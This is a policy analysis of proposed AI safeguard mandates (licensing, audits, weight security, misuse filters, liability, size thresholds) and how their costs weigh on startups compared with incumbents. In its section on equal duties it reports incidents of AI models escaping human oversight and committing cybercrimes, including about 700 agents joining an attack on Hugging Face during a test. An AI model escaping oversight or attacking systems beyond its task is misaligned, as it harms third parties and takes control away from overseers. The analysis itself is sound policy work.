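Safeguard mandates are legal duties to test, secure or restrict a model, beyond publishing information about it. They can cost far more than the reports that most state laws require. Licensing is one such mandate, and it would let a regulator decide when a model can be released. Without it, even a lab that takes half its researchers off their work for three months to test a model still makes that decision itself. Safeguard mandates may also delay a release, which is hardest on a company with nothing else to sell.

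### Which proposals go beyond disclosure

| Proposal | Stronger duty | Who owes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Law, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly outside audit | Developers above 10²⁶, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | Developers above 10²⁶, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | House bill |
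| FRONTIER Act | Obey emergency orders to suspend a model | Any developer above 10²⁶ | House bill |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Join a federal testing program before release | Any developer above 10²⁶ | Senate bill, 2025 |
| Warner bill | Give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release | Any developer of a model with dangerous abilities | Senate bill, 2026 |

The audit duties come with size tests, but the two Senate bills have none. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from releasing a model above 10²⁶ operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program. The bill sets no standard for a model to pass and doesn't mention any power to refuse one, although Reason magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page described it as approval before deployment. To comply, a developer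 must join the program and hand over whatever the department requests, which may include the training data and the model's weights (its trained parameters). The minimum fine is $1 million a day for a company of any size. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model, so it might apply to a startup that fine-tuned a large open-weight model.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, has no compute threshold. A new board would determine which abilities make a model dangerous, and the National Security Agency could then offer voluntary security guidance to developers.

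The FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), includes a requirement that resembles a license. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee, but the bill gives the official who receives the statement no stated power to reject a company. The bill's emergency orders are stronger, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and for a renewable 90 days after a full finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

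Other proposals are less settled. According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' draft would add a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft includes an evaluation program with the same name as Hawley and Blumenthal's.

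### Waiting for permission

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes full approval regulation, modeled on the agencies that oversee aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. A developer would have to argue that its model will be safe before development begins. The application is a fixed cost. In nuclear power, the reactor startup NuScale, backed by the engineering company Fluor, reported spending about $500 million and two million hours of work to get a design through American review. That is more than three times the $139 million price of a final training run at 10²⁶ operations. Nobody has proposed a review that thorough for AI in Congress, but the example shows that a license could cost more than the product it covers.

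The cost of delay is harder to see in a budget. The lab that expects $60 million in sales from a new model's first year would lose about $3.5 million of that to a 21-day wait. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% in its first quarter, which works out at about 22% in three weeks. Warner's bill might delay a release by less than 21 days, since a lab could do its own final tests during the wait. A longer review would be far more damaging. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on an ordinary new drug ten months after accepting the application. Over that time, the price of an AI model's performance would fall to about an eighth of its starting level on Roodman and Bye's average trend.

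An established lab can keep selling its previous model while it waits for a licence, but a newcomer has no earlier model to sell. An emergency suspension would also hurt newcomers more, because a lab with only one model would lose all its revenue.

The delay also depends on how officials reach a decision. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are leading developers. A startup that officials have never heard of would probably find it harder to negotiate an end to such restrictions, so it has more to gain from written criteria and deadlines.

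### What drug approval did to small companies

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA rules greatly reduced the research productivity of small companies. The largest companies lost much less productivity, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this pattern.

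The FDA's application fee for a new drug, about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, is small compared with the cost of producing the evidence for approval. The agency can waive the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) put the average cost of an approved drug at $1.4 billion in direct spending, including spending on drugs that failed, and $2.6 billion with the cost of capital. The data came from large companies that volunteered it, and other estimates are lower. A fee waiver would similarly do little for AI startups if a regulator required tests that took a year.

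Small drug companies have still survived. Kneller (2010), in *The importance of new companies for drug discovery*, traced the inventors of 252 drugs that the FDA approved from 1998 to 2007. Biotechnology companies and universities had discovered about half of the scientifically innovative ones. Many small companies take a drug through the early trials, then license it to a large company or sell themselves to one. The large company pays for the late trials and deals with the regulator. *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005) found that drugs developed in alliances were more likely to succeed in the later, more complex trials, particularly when the partner was large.

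Drug approval requirements did not stop new companies from entering the market, but they changed those companies' prospects. A small company that partners with a larger one gives up much of the profit, and the partner may not want to develop a drug that competes with its own. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that 5 to 7% of the drug company acquisitions they studied were made to shut down a potential competitor's project.

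AI labs already form alliances, usually to get computing power, but they would be in a weaker position than drug startups to trade a discovery for help with regulation. A patent lets a small drug company show its work to a large one without losing control of it, and protects the drug for years. An AI lab's lead lasts months, and a prospective partner can hire the lab's researchers instead of forming an alliance, as Microsoft did with most of Inflection's staff.

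### Hiring an auditor

An audit is mostly a fixed cost for each company, with some extra work for each model. In Illinois, the auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). This is narrower than judging whether the models are safe, so it should cost less, but no one has published a price.

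Financial audits provide a rough comparison. American law requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. A developer that barely qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would have average revenue of about $17 million a year and AI spending of $333 million. An extra $219,000 would equal 1.3% of its revenue but less than 0.1% of its AI spending. Even if the half-yearly assessments cost a very large developer $10 million a year, that would be at most 0.6% of its average annual revenue.

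Tests of AI models can be cheap to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, ran 21,730 tests of AI agents in 2025 for about $40,000. But for biological weapons or loss of control, the main expense is hiring people who can design a good test, because they are scarcer than computing power.

A shortage of auditors could hurt newcomers more than the fee does, if large labs book the best ones first. The delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Strict licensing of auditors might make the shortage worse. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, where most of the experts work. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than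 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after Congress tightened the oversight of financial auditors in 2002. Many of them were worse than the auditors who replaced them, so quality may have improved.

Startups also worry about their trade secrets, and a new lab may have little else of value. In a story that ArcaMax carried, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology lobby group, objected that one federal bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties could endanger those secrets. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets developers make auditors work on the premises and restrict their notes, and it bars any auditor with a financial interest in the company.

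Even so, an audit may improve safety more per dollar than a longer report. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modeled a supplier that decides how much to spend on preventing harm. It spends more if the penalty is larger or neglect is more likely to be exposed, and less if prevention is expensive. When the supplier controls most of the evidence, it does only the visible paperwork. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 37% when customers find it hard to switch suppliers and nobody audits independently. Easier switching reduces it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, and the analysis doesn't cover market entry or company size. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that dropping audits and keeping the paperwork would be good for either safety or startups.

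### Keeping spies out

A requirement to protect model weights from theft could impose the largest fixed cost of any safeguard in these proposals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defined five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It concluded that no lab could yet reach the highest level and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

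There seems to be no good public estimate of what high security would cost an AI lab. Prices for the secure rooms that governments use for classified work don't help much, because a lab has to protect thousands of chips that its staff use all day. If high security added a hypothetical 5% to the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center, the extra cost would be $1.9 billion. A newcomer renting a small part of that data center would pay only a small part of the $1.9 billion, so some of this fixed cost would become a variable one. But the newcomer would still have to vet its own staff and limit what each person could access. It would also work more slowly, and a small team may value speed more than money.

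Labs already have reason to prevent theft, since a stolen model could help a competitor. A law requiring security adds only the cost of protection beyond what a lab would have chosen. That extra cost may be greatest for a small lab, which pays for the protection while the public gets most of the benefit.

### Filtering misuse

Filters are the clearest example of a variable cost. A developer runs a second, smaller model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic reported that an early version of its filters, in January 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. A year later, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such filters made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Around the same time, Anthropic announced a design that added only about 1%.

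If filters added 5% to the cost of serving customers, they would have cost Anthropic $135 million in 2025, or 3% of its revenue. They would have cost Z.ai, a smaller company, about $450,000 in the first half of that year, or 1.7% of its revenue. Z.ai's share would have been lower because it spent less of its revenue on serving customers.

Building the filter is a fixed cost. Anthropic's testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early version, and someone has to keep repeating such work as attackers learn new methods. A small lab can avoid some of this work by adapting a free filter released by another company, though that filter may catch less. A law that specified how well filters must work would favor companies that could afford the testing.

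### Paying for harm

A House Democrat also proposed a bill in October 2026 to help people harmed by AI systems win damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Expected damages tend to grow with the number of users, so liability is mostly a variable cost, although the cost of defending a lawsuit is closer to fixed.

Liability can even favor small companies, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A company that could pay the full amount faces an expected cost of $1 million a year. A company with $20 million in assets faces an expected cost of only $20,000, because it would go bankrupt after paying $20 million. The smaller company therefore has less reason to be careful, and its victims would recover at most 2% of their losses.

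Compulsory insurance would solve that problem and reverse the advantage. Both companies would pay a premium of at least $1 million, which is 5% of everything the small one owns. A large company might cover some of the risk from its own funds if the law allowed it. Insurers have almost no history from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there is no standard price for covering a $1 billion AI accident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. A startup might be unable to buy a $1 billion policy at all, in which case an insurance mandate would work as a ban on the startup.

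### Models that nobody can recall

A closed lab can monitor its users, block some of them and switch the model off, but a developer that has released a model's weights has no such control over other people's copies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that monitoring the use of open-weight models is often infeasible, though a developer may be able to monitor customers who use a copy it runs itself.

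This makes some duties impossible to meet at any price. Under Warner's bill, a developer that released a model without giving the National Security Agency 21 days' access would have seven days to hand over access and withdraw the model from the market. OpenAI could do that with a closed model, but a company that had published its weights could remove only its own download page. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would face the same problem.

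Such a duty rules out open-weight release for companies of any size. It would bind Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December 2026 comparison, as much as a new lab. The indirect effect on small companies could be larger than the direct one, because so many of them fine-tune open-weight models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports in its updated version that a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued in July 2026 that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. An American rule might also do little to remove foreign models, because Chinese labs make the leading open-weight models and copies would remain available abroad.

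Open-weight developers can meet duties that apply before release as easily as anyone else. They can let officials test a model for 21 days. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing the weights as a substantial modification, so a developer would have to publish a new report but could still release them. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that this made it much harder to teach a small model about biological weapons later, and that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The model could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

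The security argument supports more testing of these models before release, because a mistake is permanent, but it doesn't require a recall duty that nobody could carry out. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, avoided such a duty by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled.

### Should small developers owe the same duties?

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to adopt binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test that July.

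The danger in such cases comes from what a model can do, and a lab with 50 employees may have a model as dangerous as a large company's. A spy who wanted that model would look for the lab with the weakest security, so exempting small labs from security duties could leave dangerous models open to theft. The argument for equal treatment is weaker for a license that covers every model above a compute threshold, including harmless ones. The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence for requiring approval before release, because it happened during a test. Duties that cover models in use inside a company, as the FRONTIER Act's assessments do, would have been more relevant. The attack also involved one of the largest labs, so it supports regulating the leaders more than it supports regulating newcomers.

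However, a safeguard that keeps a new lab out can raise prices and leave customers with fewer alternatives. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers who can't easily switch have less reason to monitor their supplier, so the supplier does less to prevent harm. Losing competitors could therefore reduce the safety that the rule was meant to provide. Whether the rule is still worth having depends on how much danger it removes, which no one has measured for any of these duties.

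### How safeguards could help a newcomer

Rules based on dangerous abilities reach the leading labs first. Those labs have to work out with the regulator what a good test looks like, and a lab some months behind can read the results. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found this pattern in American medical devices. The first device of its kind spent about seven months (34%) longer in approval than later ones. Published guidelines shortened the wait considerably. Small companies were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that the delay was too expensive for them. A lab following the frontier would benefit from the same pattern, but a startup with a new kind of model would not.

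Outside testing also lets small labs share the cost of expertise. If five labs each need a biological weapons specialist for ten weeks a year, one evaluation company can employ a single specialist for all of them. Warner's bill would also subsidize a government facility where private companies could test models. Either arrangement helps a small lab only if the lab may rely on the outside work. If the law also required a full in-house safety team, the lab would have to pay for both.

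The third possible benefit is trust. Websites choosing between Google and a competitor after the GDPR took effect almost always kept Google. A bank choosing an AI supplier may be just as cautious, and a credible certificate could persuade it to try a company it has never heard of. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied testing requirements for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. Testing delayed new stents and made them more expensive to introduce, but doctors also learned from it which ones worked. They estimated that American requirements were close to the best balance between quick, inexpensive entry and reliable information. An AI certificate would have to be equally informative. If it showed only that a company had filed its paperwork, the bank would still have good reason to choose the famous supplier.

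## Can exemptions and other design choices protect startups?

A law can spare startups the cost of an audit or a license by exempting small companies. Lawmakers then have to define "small", which is unusually hard in AI because a lab may have a hundred employees, no customers and $3 billion in the bank.

### What should a size test measure?

Compute thresholds are attractive because regulators can use a single number to identify powerful models and exempt small developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, made this argument when the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The argument gets weaker as chips get cheaper. A model's total training compute is also hard to define. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions a law would have to settle, such as whether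 developers must count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a training run fails and has to be restarted. A developer near the threshold would prefer the answers that kept it below.

A test based on training cost would adjust as chips get cheaper, but regulators would have to decide which costs to count. In May 2025, Guido Appenzeller, an investor at a16z, and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, gave the example of a Developer A that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model after Developer B spent $40 million on its initial training. A's model cost $10 million if only A's spending counts, and $50 million if B's counts too. They also estimated the cost of a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's. The final training run cost under $1,000 by their estimate, the research behind it cost millions of dollars, and all the related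 research at both companies cost close to $1 billion.

These figures show that "training cost" has no natural meaning, but a legislature can define it. SB 1047 counted only what the second company spent on fine-tuning, which puts Developer A's training cost at $10 million. Companies could exploit this rule by dividing the training of one model among themselves. a16z expects companies to get around thresholds this way, by outsourcing their training.

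Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold. A company with high revenue has a product that people pay for, so it can afford lawyers and accountants, and nobody has to reconstruct how it trained its models. Appenzeller and Perault describe this as a way to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. That is misleading, because a revenue threshold determines who must comply, not what they must do. California uses a revenue threshold to decide which developers must publish a safety framework, and much of that framework is about development.

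Where a revenue threshold is set matters as much as the choice to use revenue. Appenzeller and Perault objected to a Colorado proposal that would have covered many startups because it exempted only companies with revenue below $5 million. They thought a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would still separate small developers from large ones. But Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the Texas test would exempt one of the world's leading labs.

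Their firm invests in AI startups. It led the $2 billion funding round for Thinking Machines Lab and invested early in Safe Superintelligence. A revenue test would exempt both companies for as long as they sold little. Appenzeller also knows AI startups well through his work. In a later conversation that a16z published, he described startups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, for whom writing an impact report would be a major task.

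The same conversation included a complaint that California's test is too low, because one small company reached $500 million in annual revenue after about 15 months and would supposedly owe the same duties as Google. The company would owe those duties only if it had also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The $500 million was also a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, while California counts actual revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that launched in January 2026 and reached that rate in March 2027 could not become a large developer before January 2028.

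The Center for Data Innovation would drop these measures and define frontier models by their dangerous abilities, with a federal testing center keeping the definition up to date. This would target the danger most directly, but it would not protect startups as such, because a small lab with a dangerous model would have the same duties as a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

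### A dangerous model with no customers

Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a lab can build a powerful model before it sells anything. When Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. If it succeeded, a revenue test would impose the heavier duties only after the company had built the world's most powerful model and sold a lot of access to it. Thieves could steal the model, or the company could lose control of it, before the first sale.

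Exempting a lab like this also does little for competition. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a lab that spent $1.5 billion would use 0.13% of its budget on it. Appenzeller's seven-person startup would find it harder to spare an employee than to find the money, but a lab with $1.5 billion can hire someone to handle compliance.

California's law provides a way to reconsider its test. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's review should keep the term "large frontier developer" applying to "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with billions in funding is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department could recommend adding a spending test. But it must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would exempt the same lab from the act's heavier duties.

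### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where a careless company can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast it with drug regulation, where a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A lab can also cause harm in ways that have little to do with any one model, such as failing to vet its staff or letting a rival government steal a new training method.

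A spending test also has practical advantages. Legislators can more easily track which companies spend $1 billion than keep up with training techniques. The test would cover a lab that has no revenue but exempt nearly every startup. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one. So few companies spend this much that any attempt to do this would be easy to notice.

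The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. At its pace in the first half of 2025, Z.ai would have spent about $620 million a year, well under the threshold, and it later built a model only months behind the best in cybersecurity. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate set of rules for companies behind the frontier if there are few enough of them, along with heavy investment in protecting essential infrastructure.

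Their proposal to have developers report at regular intervals, instead of with each new model, could also increase the advantage of large companies that remain above the threshold. In the earlier example, compliance costs $1.2 million a year plus $0.8 million per model, which adds 14% to training costs at a lab with one model and 7.4% at a lab with five. Without the cost per model, those figures fall to 8.6% and 1.7%. Both labs save money, but the smaller lab's percentage goes from about twice the larger lab's to five times, because the whole cost is now fixed.

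### Three companies under five tests

Each measure misses something that another would catch. The Institute for Law and AI, in comments to a California working group, called compute thresholds effective but recommended pairing them with other tools, according to LawAI. Three invented companies show how much depends on the way a law combines its tests:

- An incumbent has $30 billion in annual revenue, spends $20 billion a year on developing AI, and trains models with 10²⁷ operations.
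- A new lab has raised $5 billion and has no revenue. It spends $1.5 billion a year and has trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations.
- A fine-tuning company has $5 million in revenue. It spent $10,000 on chips, enough for about 7×10²¹ operations, to adapt an open-weight model that had taken 2×10²⁶.

| Who must comply | Incumbent | New lab | Fine-tuning company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | Only if the original developer's compute counts |
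| Companies above $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Developers above both of those lines | Yes | No | No |
| Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers above 10²⁶ operations with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI spending | Yes | Yes | No |

The compute-only test treats the incumbent and the new lab alike, and it may burden the fine-tuning company. California's law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, offers that company some reassurance by defining a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This suggests that only the fine-tuning company's own 7×10²¹ operations count, though other wording in the law leaves some doubt.

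The revenue-only test exempts the fine-tuning company but also exempts the new lab. Taken literally, it would cover a supermarket chain that had never trained a large model. Requiring both compute and revenue would exclude the supermarket chain but still exempt the new lab.

The last test in the table covers both labs and exempts the fine-tuning company, even if the law counts the original developer's compute as the company's own. It covers the new lab because a developer needs to meet only one of the two financial conditions. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same criteria but requires a large developer to exceed both its revenue and its spending minimum, so a lab with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. An independent lab with rich investors could use this gap, but a lab controlled by a large company could not, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue.

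No version in the table handles a company like Z.ai well. The compute-only test covers it once it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the tests that add revenue or spending leave it out. A law can reduce this problem by applying a few basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, to every developer above the compute threshold and limiting the expensive duties to developers that also meet the revenue or spending test.

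### A reason to stay small

Any size test creates a jump in costs at the threshold. Suppose a company earns 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and new duties costing $2 million a year begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Growing from just under $500 million to $510 million would add about $1 million in profit but $2 million in compliance costs. The company gains from crossing the threshold only if its revenue passes $520 million.

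Few AI companies would stay below the line to avoid that cost, since one that doubled its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $520 million in three weeks. A more expensive duty would be a stronger deterrent. If crossing the line cost $50 million a year, the company would need $1 billion in revenue to come out ahead, which would take it a year to reach. Banks bunched below the thresholds in the Dodd–Frank Act, but they usually grow much more slowly than AI companies.

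Compute thresholds are easier to stay under because developers choose how much computing to use. A lab that planned a training run of 1.1×10²⁶ operations could cut it by 10%, to 0.99×10²⁶, and owe no duties under the American state laws. At $2 per chip-hour, it would also save about $15 million. The model would be slightly worse, but the lab could make up for that with distillation or by letting the model use more computing for each answer. The resulting model might be just as dangerous as the planned one, so staying under the threshold can defeat the rule's purpose without slowing the company down.

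### Raising duties gradually

One remedy is to make costs rise smoothly. If the company in the example paid a fee of 1% of its revenue above $500 million, it would owe nothing at $500 million and $2 million at $700 million. It would keep 9 of the 10 cents of profit it earned on each extra dollar of revenue, so it would always gain by growing. Fees and fines can be scaled this way, but a safety framework can't, because a company either has to write one or doesn't.

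Lawmakers can instead split the duties into steps, as the FRONTIER Act does with its three tiers. If the $2 million came in four steps of $500,000, at revenues of $500 million, $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion, the company would have to grow by only $5 million past each threshold to cover the added cost. The extra revenue needed still totals $20 million, but $15 million of it comes after the company has reached $1 billion in revenue. The disadvantage is that companies then have four thresholds to dispute.

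A tiered law should start with the duties that matter most to the public and are cheap for a small lab to meet, such as incident reporting. It is harder to decide which tier should require protection against model theft, because that protection is expensive but a small lab's model may still be worth stealing.

Phase-in periods give a company time to prepare. Under the U.S. House bill, a developer would have until 90 days after it first counted as large, or a year after the law passed, whichever was later, to publish its safety framework and hire an auditor. If its revenue doubled every year, that revenue would be about 19% higher by the end of the 90 days. The delay would also let the developer release a model before it had a framework, although the lower tier's duties would already apply.

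A phase-in can also work against newcomers. If a law gives existing models extra time, as the EU's did, only companies already in the market benefit. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day phase-in is fairer because it starts when each company becomes large.

### Simpler duties and public help

The EU AI Act has no revenue test for models above its compute threshold, but it requires the reporting commitments in its Code of Practice to reflect companies' size and capacity. The code also provides for simpler compliance by small and medium-sized companies. These allowances mainly ease reporting, and small developers must still meet the more expensive requirements, such as preventing theft of their models.

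The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized company also fits AI badly. Such a company has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in annual revenue or no more than €43 million in assets. An independent lab with 100 employees, no revenue and billions in cash could therefore qualify. Relaxing security requirements for such a lab would be a large risk, unlike simplifying its paperwork.

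Public testing services can lower the cost of compliance without lowering the standard. The British government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, so a startup doesn't have to build its own. A public service that also supplied the experts would save a startup much more. But an agency that can test only ten models a year will probably start with the leading labs, whose models are likely to be the most dangerous. If a startup had to wait for the agency's test before releasing its model, it might lose more in sales than a private test would cost. A law could avoid this by letting a developer proceed if the agency offered no appointment within, say, 30 days.

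Governments can also help startups pay for computing. A California consortium must report by January 2027 on the design and funding of CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, according to the National Law Review. Computing costs a new lab far more than compliance does, so such help could easily outweigh the burden of a rule. For example, a $20 million subsidy would cover ten years of compliance at $2 million a year.

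At $2 per chip-hour, $20 million buys about 1.4×10²⁵ operations, enough to take a startup over the European threshold in a single run. Governments that subsidize large training runs may therefore bring more startups under the rules meant for frontier labs. They also have to choose which startups to fund, and may favor companies with good political connections over those with good ideas.

### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

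Exemptions limit compliance costs to companies that can afford them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier for the Institute for Law and AI, proposes instead to cap what any company pays. Under an "automatability trigger", a legislature would pass a rule now, but the rule would take effect only when AI could do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI. Their proposal would let developers avoid an expensive early rule and let supporters of regulation pass a law now.

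Their sample law would fine anyone who exported certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that either made it at least 50% more likely that a person without advanced training could engineer a pathogen or cut the cost of doing so by at least 50%. Testing for this now requires human experts, which a large lab can manage more easily than a small one. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models, missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and was available to every company for at most $10,000 per model, which is 0.1% of the $10 million threshold.

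If 10 of every 1,000 models were dangerous, a test with these error rates would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so half of its warnings would be false. It would also be hard to show that the test met the standard. The test would have to catch about 300 dangerous models in a row to show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 1%, and the Commerce Department would struggle to find that many.

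The larger risk is that a dangerous ability arrives before the tool that makes the rule cheap to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could make regulation come too late. A backstop date, after which the rule applied whether or not the tool existed, would limit that risk but bring back some of the cost the trigger was meant to avoid. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that a pending rule would encourage companies to build the tool, because every regulated developer would be a future customer. But the leading labs are among the companies best placed to build it, and a lab that disliked the rule could delay it by not building the tool. The idea therefore depends on independent suppliers, and O'Keefe and Frazier want several so that none can overcharge small labs.

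AI could probably do much of the work that disclosure laws require, such as tracking legal changes, running standard tests and drafting reports. The developer that spends $2 million a year on compliance, including $1.5 million on specialists, would spend $800,000 if AI did 80% of the specialists' work at negligible cost. The savings would be larger relative to a small lab's budget, but this work was never the largest cost of regulation.

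Automation would do much less to reduce the cost of the expensive safeguards. O'Keefe and Frazier list physical security, some testing that needs people, and compulsory waiting periods as costs that would remain. Software can monitor a data center's network, but it can't physically guard the building or shorten a waiting period set by law. Even if an AI completed every form for free, a six-month wait could cost a startup about half of a new model's first-year sales.

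## Have large AI companies sought rules that would burden their rivals?

Companies that lobby the American government must file public reports on the issues they raised. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) used software to sort more than 20,000 of these reports by whether the company wanted stricter or looser rules. Larger companies were more likely to want stricter rules. Among companies with the same amount of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than those at the 25th, according to Macedoni and Weinberger's summary of the work.

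They think large companies support rules with mostly fixed costs because such rules reduce competition. The pattern was strongest where reducing competition would be most profitable, which is in concentrated industries and those with mainly fixed compliance costs, such as pharmaceuticals. Their theory also predicts that companies of every size will oppose a rule that only raises the cost of each unit, such as a cigarette tax.

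### How reliable is the lobbying study?

Macedoni and Weinberger labeled a sample of the reports by hand and trained software on it to label the rest, because words like "support" don't show whether a company wanted more or less regulation. One company reported its support for a congressional resolution against the Environmental Protection Agency's findings on greenhouse gases, so it was asking for less regulation. Other reports contain the word "opposition" only because it is in the title of a bill they list. The researchers put the software's accuracy at 86 to 87%, and found no systematic bias when they checked another sample by hand.

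Their earlier draft, *Lobbying for Regulations* (2024), gives reason for caution. In the hand-labeled sample, 1,434 reports supported stricter regulation, 387 opposed it and 1,265 were unclear. The better of two programs labeled 86% correctly. But a program that mislabeled every opposing report and got the rest right would have scored 87%, so the 86% figure doesn't establish that the program could identify opposing reports. When the researchers ran it on all the reports, it labeled about 97% of those it judged to have a clear position as supportive, compared with 79% in the hand-labeled sample.

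The draft also estimated that a company with ten times the sales of another in the same sector was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. The 12-point estimate uses only reports that mention specific regulatory costs, and it holds capital constant. Those changes may be improvements, but such a large increase between versions means the estimate depends heavily on the method.

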